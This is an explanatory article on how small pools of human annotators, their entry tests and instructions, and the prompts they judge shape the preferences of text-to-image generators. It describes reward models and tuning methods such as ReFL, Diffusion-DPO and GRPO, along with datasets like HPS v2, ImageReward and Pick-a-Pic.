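# Whose preferences a text-to-image model serves when it is trained on a small group of annotators

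## How an image generator is trained on human preferences

A text-to-image model, or generator, turns a written request (the prompt) into a picture. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Qwen-Image are well-known examples. A generator first learns from a very large collection of captioned images, and developers often follow this with a second, much smaller round of training. In that round, people called annotators compare pictures generated for the same prompt, and the developers adjust the generator to produce more of what the annotators preferred. Sometimes there are only a few dozen annotators.

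An image generator might produce two pictures for the prompt "a country road in an Impressionist style". One shows an empty road in pale, broken strokes of grey and green. The other has a woman with a parasol, poppies along the verge and strong afternoon light. Both match the prompt, and neither has a mangled tree or an extra arm. Somebody who wants a quiet print for a study will probably choose the empty road, and somebody else will find it dull. Training on comparisons makes one kind of road more likely for everyone who types that prompt afterwards, so it matters whose ranking the generator learns.

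### From noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a captioned image with random noise in a known proportion, and a neural network estimates from the mixture and the caption how to undo the mixing. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the mixture as `x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε`, where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network learns to estimate ε − x_0, the direction from image to noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and follows the estimates in reverse, typically for a few dozen small steps.

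A network that estimates noise well has learned what both good and bad captioned images look like. Its training objective doesn't measure whether anyone likes the pictures it generates. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and annotators compare these pictures.

### From comparisons to a score

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) carried out every step from selecting prompts to tuning the generator, and later systems still follow that outline. They selected 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by real users, with four to nine pictures for each. Annotators ranked the pictures for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of k pictures without ties yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine pictures give 36. After two months of work, the team had 8,878 usable prompts and 136,892 comparisons, which together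 form a preference dataset. They used this dataset to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a picture and returns a single number, the score.

The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of picture A being preferred to picture B depends only on the difference between their scores. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

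`−log σ( f(T, x_better) − f(T, x_worse) )`

T is the prompt, x_better is the picture the annotator preferred, and x_worse is the one they rejected. The reward model f gives picture x a score of f(T, x) for that prompt. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns any difference d into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the annotator preferred the road with the poppies, and the reward model currently gives it 1.2 and the empty road 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the empty road, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training then adjusts the two scores to lower the loss, and the adjustment is more than twice as large in the second case, where the model had the order wrong. Adding 5 to both scores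 would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

The function f takes a prompt and a picture but no information about the annotator, so when two people disagree about the road, their choices push the same two scores in opposite directions. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained another widely used reward model with a softmax over the two pictures, which looks different but reduces to the same formula for a pair.

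### Four uses of a score

A trained reward model costs almost nothing to run compared with an annotator, and developers use it at several points in a generator's life.

One use comes before the generator exists. Wu and colleagues note that an aesthetic predictor, trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated images, took part in cleaning the training data of Stable Diffusion. A judgement of taste had thus shaped that generator before anyone tuned it. Developers can also filter a generator's own output. They score several pictures per prompt, keep the best as new training examples, and keep the worst with the label "Weird image." so that the generator learns to tell them apart. (Some filtering needs no annotators. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes filters that drop images for being too bright, too dark or too saturated, which is also a view about how pictures ought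 to look.)

The score can also be used to choose among several pictures from the generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues took the highest-scoring picture out of 64 and found that human judges preferred it to the unaided generator's output 73% of the time. When they instead tuned the generator on the same score, judges preferred its pictures only 58% of the time. But choosing requires generating 64 pictures for every one the user sees, which explains the interest in tuning, the third use of the score.

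The fourth use of a preference score is to rank rival generators. Wu and colleagues scored 20 of them on 3,200 prompts and published the results as a benchmark. ImageReward's average scores ranked six generators in the same order as human judges did, though six is a small number and the judges were the researchers themselves. Wu and colleagues explain that an earlier version of their score could not fairly grade a generator it had helped to train. A less obvious form of this circularity remains when a developer tunes a generator on one score and reports another from a similar annotator pool, because a high grade then mainly shows how close the generator has come to that pool's preferences.

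### Tuning the generator

Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which Xu, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts the generator's weights to raise the reward model's score. Because the reward model is differentiable, a program can calculate how the score would change with each pixel, and from that how it would change with each weight in the generator.

1. Take a prompt and a fresh sample of random noise.
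2. Pick a stopping point at random among the last ten of the 40 drawing steps, and run the generator up to it without recording the calculation.
3. Run one more step, this time recording it, and jump straight to an estimate of the finished picture.
4. Score the estimate with the reward model.
5. Trace the score back through the picture into the generator, and change the generator's weights slightly in the direction that raises it.

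Between these rounds, the generator also trains on ordinary captioned images, which limits overfitting to the score. The stopping point is late because every unfinished picture scores badly up to about step 15, and the reward model can tell good ones from bad only after about step 30. Always using the last step made training unstable.

Human judges preferred the tuned generator to the original in 58.8% of comparisons on prompts from real users. In the same experiment, a rival method called RAFT repeatedly retrained the generator on its own highest-scoring pictures, and RAFT's win rate fell from 50% after one round to 21% after three.

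Diffusion-DPO dispenses with the reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models, and its first version learned from the Pick-a-Pic comparisons, as *Emotion-Director* (2025) recounts, which came from users of a web application. The developers keep a frozen copy of the original generator as a reference. They add noise to the preferred and the rejected picture and let both the copy and the generator in training estimate that noise. Write E for the squared error of an estimate. The loss, in the form that *ColorFLUX* (2026) gives, is then

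`−log σ( −(β/2) · [ (E_new(better) − E_ref(better)) − (E_new(worse) − E_ref(worse)) ] )`

where "new" is the generator in training, "ref" is the frozen copy and β sets how sharply the loss responds. At the start the two are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the error on the preferred picture has fallen from 0.20 to 0.18, while the error on the rejected one has risen from 0.20 to 0.21. The bracket is −0.03. With β at 100, for easy arithmetic, σ receives 1.5 and the loss drops to about 0.20. The generator has become better at reconstructing what the annotator liked, relative to where it began, and worse at what the annotator turned down.

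This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with f replaced by the ratio between the probabilities that the tuned and the reference model assign to an output. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this ratio as an implicit reward. The annotators therefore matter as much as before, but there is no longer a separate reward model that an outsider could download and test.

### Methods in use in 2026

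The detailed recipes that developers have published this year mostly use reinforcement learning rather than ReFL. In reinforcement learning, the generator draws a picture, receives a score and adjusts. The most common form is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator draws a group of pictures for one prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the standard deviation. In a group with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a picture that scores 1.1 gets +1.5. Training then makes pictures like it more likely and below-average pictures less likely. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers on this approach since the middle of 2025. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which started this work, adds randomness to the drawing steps so that the pictures in a group differ meaningfully.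 It can also penalise the generator for drifting from its original state. Without this penalty, tuning on human preferences made the pictures much less varied.

Xu, Gao and colleagues tuned Qwen-Image-2.0 with a GRPO-based method and gained 78 points on a public leaderboard. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used a related method, DiffusionNFT. It adds fresh noise to finished pictures and trains on those instead of working back through the drawing steps. They trained their preference reward on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where visitors choose blind between two generators' pictures. Their tuned version of the generator FLUX.2 gained 69 points there. Direct preference optimisation is also still used. Qwen-Image, in August 2025, was tuned mostly with this method, with GRPO kept for smaller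 refinements.

The older scores have stayed in use longer than the older tuning methods. Ban and colleagues, for example, used PickScore, from 2023, as a second reward in their experiments. The Bradley-Terry loss is also still used, although Xu, Gao and colleagues dropped it for their final system. They instead asked annotators to rate single pictures from 1 to 5 and trained the reward model to reproduce the ratings. They judged that the resulting generator drew finer textures with fewer faults, but their published evidence is a set of example pictures, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

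### Fidelity, defects and taste

An annotator may prefer one picture to another for any of three reasons, and the comparison is recorded the same way in each case. The rejected picture may leave out something the prompt asked for, which is a failure of fidelity. It may have a technical defect such as six fingers, a smeared face or garbled lettering. Or it may follow the prompt and have no defects, but the annotator likes the other one better.

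How much each reason counts depends heavily on the instructions. Wu and colleagues asked their annotators to rank by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and told them to put an attractive, clean picture above a badly distorted one even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. In one of their worked examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and the annotator should rank a clean picture with elf ears instead of horns above a blurred and malformed one. Xu, Liu and colleagues also usually ranked realism and harmlessness above the match to the prompt. (They call that match "alignment" and realism "fidelity", which can confuse readers comparing the papers.) Xu, Gao and colleagues had their annotators consider the match to the prompt first, then distortion, then texture, and aesthetic appeal last. If the malformed cat did have its horns, it would win under these 2026 rules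 and lose under the 2023 ones, even if the annotators' preferences were the same.

Recent systems try to separate the mixture into its parts. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions (is there a road? is the style Impressionist?), and rewarded the generator for the share answered "yes". Further checks caught unrequested additions, garbled text and drift into photographic realism. FLUX.2 tuned on the Arena preference score alone beat the untuned version in 51% of comparisons, and its pictures tended towards generic embellishment. Adding the question-based rewards raised the figure to 64%. Another language model judged these comparisons, but the leaderboard gain came from human votes.

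The line between fidelity and taste is not sharp, so there is some room to dispute whether a given picture disobeys the user or merely displeases an annotator. Ban and colleagues use the country road as an example of a prompt that leaves the generator free, where adding a woman or flowers breaks no instruction. They used a language model to sort prompts into strict, neutral and open, and two of the researchers blindly labelled 400 prompts to check it. The model's labels matched theirs on 78% of the prompts, or 90% when the only question was whether a prompt was strict.

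Still, the three differ in what an annotator contributes. When judging fidelity and defects, annotators mostly report what they see. A user who asked for horns and got ears would have the same complaint in Lagos or Beijing, and a different group of careful annotators would mostly reach the same verdict. The question of whose preferences count matters most for taste, because there is no fact to detect and a different group could legitimately give a different score.

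The question of whose preferences a model serves also becomes more pressing as generators improve. Xu, Gao and colleagues observe that with strong models, both pictures in a comparison usually match the prompt and have no distortion, so annotators choose between them on texture and looks. A preference dataset from 2026 will therefore contain proportionately more judgments about beauty, and fewer about defects such as broken hands, than one from 2023. The system Xu, Gao and colleagues built has a separate reward for portraits, for which annotators rated facial attractiveness to capture "the standards of human beauty". Three years earlier, Xu, Liu and colleagues had conceded that one reward model's preferences are "not representative of the multiplicity of human aesthetics", and suggested training a variety of reward models. Ban and colleagues had 5 million votes to work from but trained only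 one reward model.

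## Who the annotators are and how they are chosen

Developers get their comparisons mainly by hiring people to judge pictures, usually through an annotation company, or by collecting the choices users make while generating pictures for their own purposes. Hired annotators take a test and follow written instructions. Users do neither, and the developers may know little about them beyond an account name. HPS v2 and ImageReward use comparisons from hired annotators, PickScore uses comparisons from users, and the newest version of the HPS series uses both.

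### The contractors behind HPS v2 and ImageReward

For HPS v2, Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 contractors in the spring of 2023. Fifty ranked pictures, and seven checked their work. Thirty-two were women and 25 were men. Thirteen were aged 18 to 25, 37 were 25 to 35, and seven were 35 or above (the bands overlap at the edges). Of the 57, 50 had attended a college or university, and 35 worked full time. The team describes them as "average annotators" without special training in art appreciation. Yet the paper's table of datasets lists them, like ImageReward's annotators, as "Expert", which can mean little more there than that they were hired and trained.

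The paper's statements about pay also don't quite fit together. In a checklist at the end of the paper, the team lists hourly wages of 20 yuan for labelers, a little under three US dollars, and 25 yuan for checkers, but in the datasheet some pages later they write that the annotators preferred to keep their salaries private. The payment in yuan and a warning in the guidelines about names that machine translation may garble suggest that the contractors worked in China and read the prompts in translation.

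The labelers worked from 15 March to 3 June. For the training part of the dataset, they ranked 107,515 groups of four pictures, with one person ranking each group. Each ranking gives six comparisons, for a total of 645,090. If the 50 labelers shared the work evenly, each ranked about 2,150 groups and supplied nearly 13,000 comparisons, so one labeler's personal taste could have influenced 2% of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

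Wu, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may carry the biases of these 57 people. Outsiders have no good way to measure those biases, because the team did not record which annotator made which choice. A reader can see how many women took part but not whether they ranked differently from the men, and cannot retrain the model without one eccentric labeler's rankings.

For ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues recruited annotators through a professional annotation company. Of these annotators, 95.8% had at least a college-level education, far above the share in any country's adult population. The researchers describe the wages as "legal market prices". Here too, one person annotated each prompt and an inspector checked the work. The researchers concede that using several people per prompt might have given more consistent data.

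### Entry tests

Applicants to the HPS v2 pool attended an orientation and then ranked 300 groups of pictures. The checkers cross-checked at least 10% of the tasks by comparing the labeler's first choice with their own answer. They measured recall at 2, which presumably counts a success when the labeler's first choice is among the checker's top two. This is a lenient measure, because with four pictures in a group, a labeler who picked at random would succeed half the time.

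Wu, Hao and colleagues regarded preference as subjective, so they decided case by case instead of setting a fixed pass mark. They would hire an applicant with low recall who could explain their choices adequately. They hired 61% of applicants, which implies that between 80 and 95 people applied, and continued to spot-test annotators after hiring them. Letting applicants explain their choices probably kept some people with unusual taste from being rejected, but it also favoured people who can put their taste into words. The explanations had to satisfy the team whose own rankings served as the answer key.

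Xu, Liu and colleagues were stricter. Applicants studied the instructions and worked examples, then took a test. The researchers calculated how often each applicant agreed with them and with the other annotators, and did not hire those with low agreement. Once the work began, quality inspectors double-checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to someone else.

The researchers also filtered the held-out test set for the finished reward model, taking its 466 prompts from annotators who agreed with them more often than the rest did. ImageReward's headline accuracy of 65.1% therefore measures how well it predicts those annotators' preferences. It may well do worse on the other annotators, and the figure is a poor guide to how well it would predict the public's preferences.

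There is a reasonable case for tests of this kind, because people paid by the hour to rank thousands of pictures can get bored, stop reading the prompts and click at random, leaving the team with a useless dataset. But a low agreement figure looks the same whether the applicant was careless or has different taste. Wu, Hao and colleagues write that when two annotators diverge in their own data, it is usually hard to tell noise from a real difference in aesthetic criteria. A shared answer key does little harm when the task is counting fingers, but when applicants choose between two well-made pictures, it tends to produce a pool that agrees with whoever wrote the key.

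By 2025, professional artists were supplying the answers used to test applicants. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the one behind HPS v2, asked 20 professional artists to annotate 600 pairs of pictures. Each applicant then judged 20 of these pairs, drawn at random, and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16.

This test is demanding. If the 20 answers are independent, someone guessing at random passes about 0.6% of the time. An applicant who agrees with the artists' verdict on 65% of pairs passes about 12% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% passes about 63% of the time. Ma and colleagues report that the artists reached an "80% convergence rate". If that means a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, a typical artist would fail the test more than a third of the time.

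Testing annotators against artists' answers helps because artists notice wrong shadows and impossible joints that other people miss. But it also favors the profession's taste, and the HPS series had managed two years earlier with people who had no such training. Ma and colleagues state that they set no fixed standard of acceptance during the main annotation because preference is subjective, but the test had already removed most of the people who disagreed with the artists. Between 9 and 19 of the remaining annotators judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs where nearly all of them agreed.

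### What the instructions decide in advance

The instructions from Wu, Hao and colleagues asked annotators for "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which covers both what the annotator likes and what people in general would like. An annotator who likes murky, half-abstract pictures has to decide which of the two to answer. Annotators also know that a checker may compare their answers with the checker's own, so the safe choice is to guess what the checker will like.

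Under the same guidelines, a labeler should prefer a clean picture to a distorted one that fits the prompt better, and should use the prompt to decide mainly when two pictures are about equally appealing. In the example given, the prompt describes a ginger-haired mouse mechanic in blue overalls, and a labeler who can't choose on looks should prefer the picture that has the mouse mechanic in it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues asked annotators to imagine themselves as customers and consider which pictures they would prefer to receive from an "AI painter". Annotators first scored each picture from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, for fidelity, and overall. They then ranked the pictures by dragging them into five slots, with at most two in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier scores. An annotator who saw all the pictures side by side and preferred a lower-scoring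 one had to go back and change the scores or give up the preference.

Some of the ImageReward instructions set rules about custom. Under fidelity (things should have their true shape and characteristics), the annotators read that Spider-Man has two legs, that a unicorn has one horn, and that people eat noodles with utensils, so a picture of someone eating noodles with their hands is incorrect. The rules about legs and horns follow from what Spider-Man and unicorns are, but the noodle rule is about table manners. It probably catches many botched pictures of chopsticks, but annotators following it would also mark down a good picture of a toddler eating spaghetti by hand.

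Nudity raises a similar problem. The instructions' list of frequent questions includes one about bare breasts, described as common in sculpture and painting but generally considered inappropriate, "especially in the Chinese cultural environment". The researchers answered that nudity is acceptable where the prompt calls for artistic creation but breaks the rules where it shows real people. They also asked annotators to flag any picture that caused psychological discomfort, judging by their own feelings. Since harmlessness usually outranked the match to the prompt, a picture could be marked down for upsetting these annotators even when a user had asked for something frightening. An equally careful team, in the same country or another, could have made all of these decisions differently.

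Many prompts contained words from Western culture and artists' names that some annotators didn't recognise. The researchers supplied a machine translation into Chinese and recommended an image search. If an unfamiliar word didn't seem to affect the scoring, annotators could ignore it and judge the picture as a whole. Images for a prompt requesting a particular illustrator's style may therefore have been ranked by someone who had only just looked up the illustrator's work, or had never seen it. Annotators could skip a limited number of tasks that upset or confused them.

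### Users who choose for themselves

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the exported chat history of a channel on Discord, a messaging service, instead of recruiting annotators. People in the channel used Stable Diffusion through a bot. A user typed a prompt, the bot replied with several pictures, usually four, and the user sent one back for refinement. A program can recognise this pattern in the chat history, and each time it appeared the team recorded the picture the user sent back as preferred and the others as rejected. The dataset contains 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, with an average of nine or ten per person and no more than 267 from any one person.

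These users followed no guidelines and took no test. Their choices mean something different from a contractor's, because they were deciding which picture to develop further. They could reasonably choose a rough picture with a promising composition over a finished but dull one.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application to collect the preferences in *Pick-a-Pic* and advertised it on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The user writes a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces each rejected picture with a new one until the user changes the prompt. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account and explicitly agreed that the team could publish their choices. By the time of the paper, 6,394 people had made 968,965 choices. PickScore was trained on a filtered subset of 583,747 examples from 4,375 users.

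That is about 133 examples per user, while each HPS v2 labeler supplied nearly 13,000 comparisons on average. One person's quirks therefore had roughly a hundred times more influence in the hired pool. The number of examples per user varied, since the limit on interactions began at 1,000 per user and the team raised it from time to time.

To screen annotators, Kirstain and colleagues banned people who ran several copies of the application at once or judged pictures unreasonably fast. These checks are based on behavior rather than on which pictures people prefer, so they can catch carelessness without removing unusual taste. But the team also banned users who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe images and discarded their choices, which does filter by taste.

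The pool is still peculiar, because its members are people who, in 2023, followed image generation on social media closely enough to try a research prototype. Researchers can learn little from a login about a person's age, country or occupation. Wu, Hao and colleagues defended the use of contractors by arguing that anonymous users make it hard to control quality or analyse bias. Xu, Liu and colleagues similarly complained that clicks collected online are noisy and follow no consistent standard.

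Kirstain and colleagues replied in effect that no training can tell contractors what a user had in mind. The user's mental picture is often vague and the prompt leaves much of it out, so only the user knows which result comes closer. To test how much an outsider can recover, the researchers asked other people to predict the users' choices. These people scored 68.0% on a measure that gives half points for ties, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. The researchers call them "human experts", although they were the researchers' friends and colleagues.

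The result supports the view that outsiders miss a good deal, though it can't show whether they misjudged what the user intended or just liked different pictures. It also doesn't establish that users' choices produce a better generator. PickScore beat ImageReward by 70.5% to 61.1% on the Pick-a-Pic test, but lost by 62.8% to 65.1% on ImageReward's test. Each reward model did better on judgements from its own pool, roughly as one would expect if the two pools of annotators have somewhat different preferences. Kirstain and colleagues point out that the models also differ in size, amount of data and range of prompts, so the pools may not account for the whole gap.

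Researchers building later datasets have been less strict about this distinction. Ma and colleagues added 331,955 pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator popular with artists, and used the selections its users had made on Discord as labels. Their dataset and score therefore combine comparisons from annotators who passed the artists' test with comparisons from Midjourney users who took no test. The 5 million Arena votes that Ban and colleagues used in 2026 also come from self-selected users, though an Arena visitor is comparing two generators and may have no use for either picture.

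### The raters behind LAION's aesthetic predictor

The aesthetic predictor that helped to select Stable Diffusion's training images has probably had a wider influence than any of these scores. LAION, a non-profit that compiles open image datasets, released it in 2022. It scores an image from 1 to 10 without taking a prompt into account. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how LAION made the predictor, using a blog post, code and data repositories, and a ten-minute video. LAION trained it on three sets of ratings.

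| Dataset | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (2012) | 255,530 photographs | 210.1 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (2022) | 146,372 generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos (2022) | 26,730 pictures from the web | 1.48 | 18 LAION volunteers |

Simulacra's ratings came from a narrower group than the number of raters in the table suggests. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected them through a Discord bot that he shared in AI art communities. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, and the other 244 people gave the rest. The dataset's documentation assumes, without a survey, that most raters lived in the United States and Europe, and warns that the ratings will lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

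Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder and a German high-school teacher, combined the three datasets on his own, in a way that gave some raters far more influence than others. He included each dataset once and averaged the ratings for each picture. The predictor's target for a contest photograph is therefore the mean of some 200 votes, while for most of the generated pictures and logos it is one person's rating. If every picture counted equally in training, one enthusiast's rating of a generated picture carried as much weight as the votes of 200 photographers on a contest photograph.

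The raters had also answered different questions. Schuhmann meant the predictor to estimate how much people like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The photographers had voted in contests between pictures on the same theme, and themes with a negative mood, such as fear, drew lower votes. Unlike the people who rated the Simulacra pictures, the photographers had not agreed to the use of their votes or their photographs.

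Taylor and colleagues conclude that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste. His own account partly supports this. In the video he explains that a simple model looked best to him "just from visual inspection", and that he weighted the datasets according to his "subjective taste". Still, the claim is a little strong, since he was choosing among versions of a model already trained on ratings from at least several hundred other people. Schuhmann also invited others to improve on his work with newer models and larger sets of ratings, but as of January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

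### Models in place of annotators

Once a team has trained a reward model, it can use the model to label pictures that no annotator has compared. Wu, Sun and colleagues did so with the classifier they had trained on Discord users' choices. They applied it to pictures from DiffusionDB. For the n pictures that share a prompt, the classifier's scores turn into shares p that add up to one, and the team kept the top picture as a good example if

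`p > α/n`

where α sets how clear the win has to be. Take four pictures and, for illustration, an α of 1.5. The winner then needs a share above 0.375. A picture that scores one point above three equal rivals gets e/(e + 3), or about 0.48, and so qualifies. With the scores reversed, the same rule picked out the bad examples. The generator then trained on both kinds, with the classifier's verdicts standing in for the users' own.

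Labels of this kind pass on any systematic preference of those users and any mistake the classifier made about them. Preferences can also pass from one project to another. Ma and colleagues ran an aesthetic predictor over pictures from the internet and kept the top 10% in each category, 57,759 in all, before their annotators saw any photographs. The annotators could then compare these photographs with generated pictures, but they could not vote for any that the predictor had rejected.

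Automated scores also reflect annotators' preferences only as they were when collected. Xu, Liu and colleagues hoped for a "virtual evaluator" that would not depend on human annotators, but in practice such a model still depends on the answers past annotators gave. When Ban and colleagues used PickScore in 2026, they relied on comparisons that users had made three years earlier between images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its contemporaries. If those users have since grown tired of glossy fantasy portraits, the score won't reflect the change.

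A general multimodal language model, which takes both text and pictures as input, can also judge pictures. The user describes what to look for, and the model applies that description along with whatever it learned about good pictures from its training data. This makes judging cheap and fast, and the model can explain each verdict in words. But its developers did not train it on one identifiable pool's comparisons of pictures, so there is no list of annotators whose age, pay or schooling anyone could publish.

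Repeated judgements by one model also add less than they seem to. If 50 labelers rank the same pictures, their individual quirks partly cancel out. Combining 50 rankings from one language model cancels some random variation, but not a consistent bias, such as one toward symmetrical faces. A team could use several models, although models with similar training data may well share biases.

When a language model does the annotation, people still write the instructions and decide whether its answers are good enough, but fewer people are involved. Ban and colleagues checked how well a language model had sorted their prompts by comparing its answers with those of two people, both researchers on the project. This is fairly harmless for a task with a mostly factual answer, such as whether a picture contains the road that the prompt asked for. Ban and colleagues gave the language model questions of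 that sort and trained their preference reward on human votes, which seems sensible. A language model's answer is harder to defend when the question is which of two faultless pictures of a road is more beautiful, because the answer doesn't represent the taste of any particular group of people.

### What developers disclose

To work out whose taste a score reflects, outsiders would need to know how many annotators there were, something about their backgrounds, what test they passed, what instructions they followed, and how much each contributed. None of the 2023 teams published all of this. Wu, Hao and colleagues gave the fullest account of who the annotators were, but kept no user IDs linking choices to individuals. Xu, Liu and colleagues published their instructions at length, without which no one could dispute the noodle example. Kirstain and colleagues kept anonymised user IDs, which in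 principle let others group the choices by person, though not by age or country.

Documentation can also be hard to find. LAION's blog post mentions the LAION-Logos ratings but doesn't link to them. Taylor and colleagues had to search LAION's Discord server, where they found an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains where the data is. The dataset came with a one-sentence explanation. Before their audit, a Stable Diffusion user would have struggled to learn that 18 volunteers had helped decide which images the generator trained on.

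Commercial developers vary in how much they publish. The developers of Qwen-Image-2.0 have described their annotators' criteria, the order of those criteria and the rating scale, but such instructions are only part of what shapes a pool's judgements. Stability AI has become less open about its training data. It named the LAION datasets as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, Taylor and colleagues found only a reference on the model card to "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". They suggest that lawsuits and public criticism over the LAION datasets may have made developers more guarded. Readers can't tell from the model card's description whether the filtering used an aesthetic score or, if it did, whose ratings the score was trained on.

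## How prompts and candidate pictures limit what annotators can express

An annotator who would like the Impressionist country road to be empty can express that only if one of the candidate pictures shows an empty road. If every candidate includes a woman with a parasol, the annotator has to choose among those, and the dataset doesn't record the preference for an empty road. Prompts set a similar limit. If no prompt asks for a plant, the dataset can't record a taste for plain botanical drawings.

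The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more annotators would not help. Suppose, for simplicity, that a picture's score is a weighted sum of two features:

`score = w_colour · saturation + w_detail · sharpness`

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, so if both pictures are equally saturated, the colour term cancels and the comparison carries no information about w_colour, however strongly the annotator feels about bright colours. If no pair differs in colour, w_colour stays undetermined however many comparisons are collected. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a linear score of this kind to argue that a reward model's error falls as the differences within pairs become more varied.

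The trained reward model still scores the muted picture. PickScore and HPS v2 both started from CLIP, a network that had learned to match images with captions from the web. Where the annotators had nothing to choose between, the score depends on what CLIP had already learned, or on a loose resemblance to pictures the annotators did compare. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects choices the annotators made.

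### Whose requests become prompts

ImageReward and HPS v2 both took prompts from *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), a collection scraped from Stable Diffusion's official Discord server. The prompts came from channels where early users could run the generator before its public release. Wang, Montoya and colleagues suspect that these users were AI-art enthusiasts who had tried other generators, and warn that the prompts may not represent novices or specialised fields such as medical imaging. A language detector classed 98.3% of the 1.8 million unique prompts as English, and German came next with about 5,200.

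The prompts are also alike in style. Wu and colleagues found that about 15.0% name Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, and 28.5% contain "artstation", a portfolio site popular with game and film artists. Wang and colleagues explain that people commonly added phrases such as "trending on artstation" to get more detailed pictures, often without knowing why they worked, so a prompt that names Rutkowski didn't necessarily come from an admirer of his work. The prompts therefore represent one online community in 2022, whose members often wanted highly detailed digital art and had learned the same ways of asking for it. A teacher who needs a diagram, or someone writing in Bengali, would find few prompts like theirs.

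Stereotypes can also enter through the prompts, before annotators compare any pictures. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024), a study of 1.8 million prompts, suggests that users want stereotyped depictions of both sexes.

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues chose their 10,000 prompts with an algorithm that measures how similar prompts are and selects a varied set. This reduces near-duplicates, but the set still contains only requests that someone had typed. For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues also used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, which make up just over a quarter of the training prompts. One describes a pair of skis against a gate. Kirstain and colleagues call such captions mundane and argue that people mainly want generators for fiction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even with both sources, their prompts overlook logos and graphic design,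 where designers judge pictures by their own criteria.

Some Pick-a-Pic users kept comparing images for the same prompt. According to Wu and colleagues, prompts that occur more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the unique prompts but 34.9% of the comparisons. Applied to PickScore's training examples, those percentages imply that about 1,760 prompts average about 115 comparisons each, while the rest average about 11. The web application encourages this repetition by supplying new images to compare for as long as the user keeps the same prompt.

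Kirstain and colleagues reduced the effect when they trained PickScore. They weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, so a prompt with 115 comparisons counts about as much in total as a prompt with 11. This weighting is part of their training method, not the dataset, so a developer who tunes a generator directly on the comparisons has to repeat it or accept the skew. Counting every prompt equally also gives users who change prompts often more influence than users who spend a long time on one picture.

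### Rewriting the prompts

Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT to reduce each user-written prompt from DiffusionDB to one short sentence and remove anything that had "nothing to do with the main content". Their examples were resolution, sharpness, light, image quality, authors and online platforms.

One user asked for the goddess Isis as a queen, in the manner of the painters John Berkey and Peter Mohrbacher. The prompt also asked for high fantasy, a Renaissance oil painting, realism, a master study and hyper-realism. ChatGPT returned "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." It removed both painters, as the instruction required, but it also removed the oil painting, although the instruction doesn't list the medium among the things to remove. In the other example that Wu and colleagues print, ChatGPT kept the style words "digital painting" but dropped part of the content,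 the actor Robert Redford, whom the user had apparently wanted to see as a *Star Wars* character.

Rewriting the prompts made sense because a generator that has never seen the word "artstation" can't respond to it, so comparing generators on such prompts favours those trained on captions that include it. Contradictory prompts also make it hard for annotators to judge whether a picture matches. Wu and colleagues say that the Isis prompt contradicts itself by asking for both a Renaissance oil painting and realism. The rewriting made names of artists and platforms rarer, and also reduced contradictions, as judged by ChatGPT. Without it, roughly one in seven of the prompts used to train the reward model would have asked for pictures in the style of a single painter.

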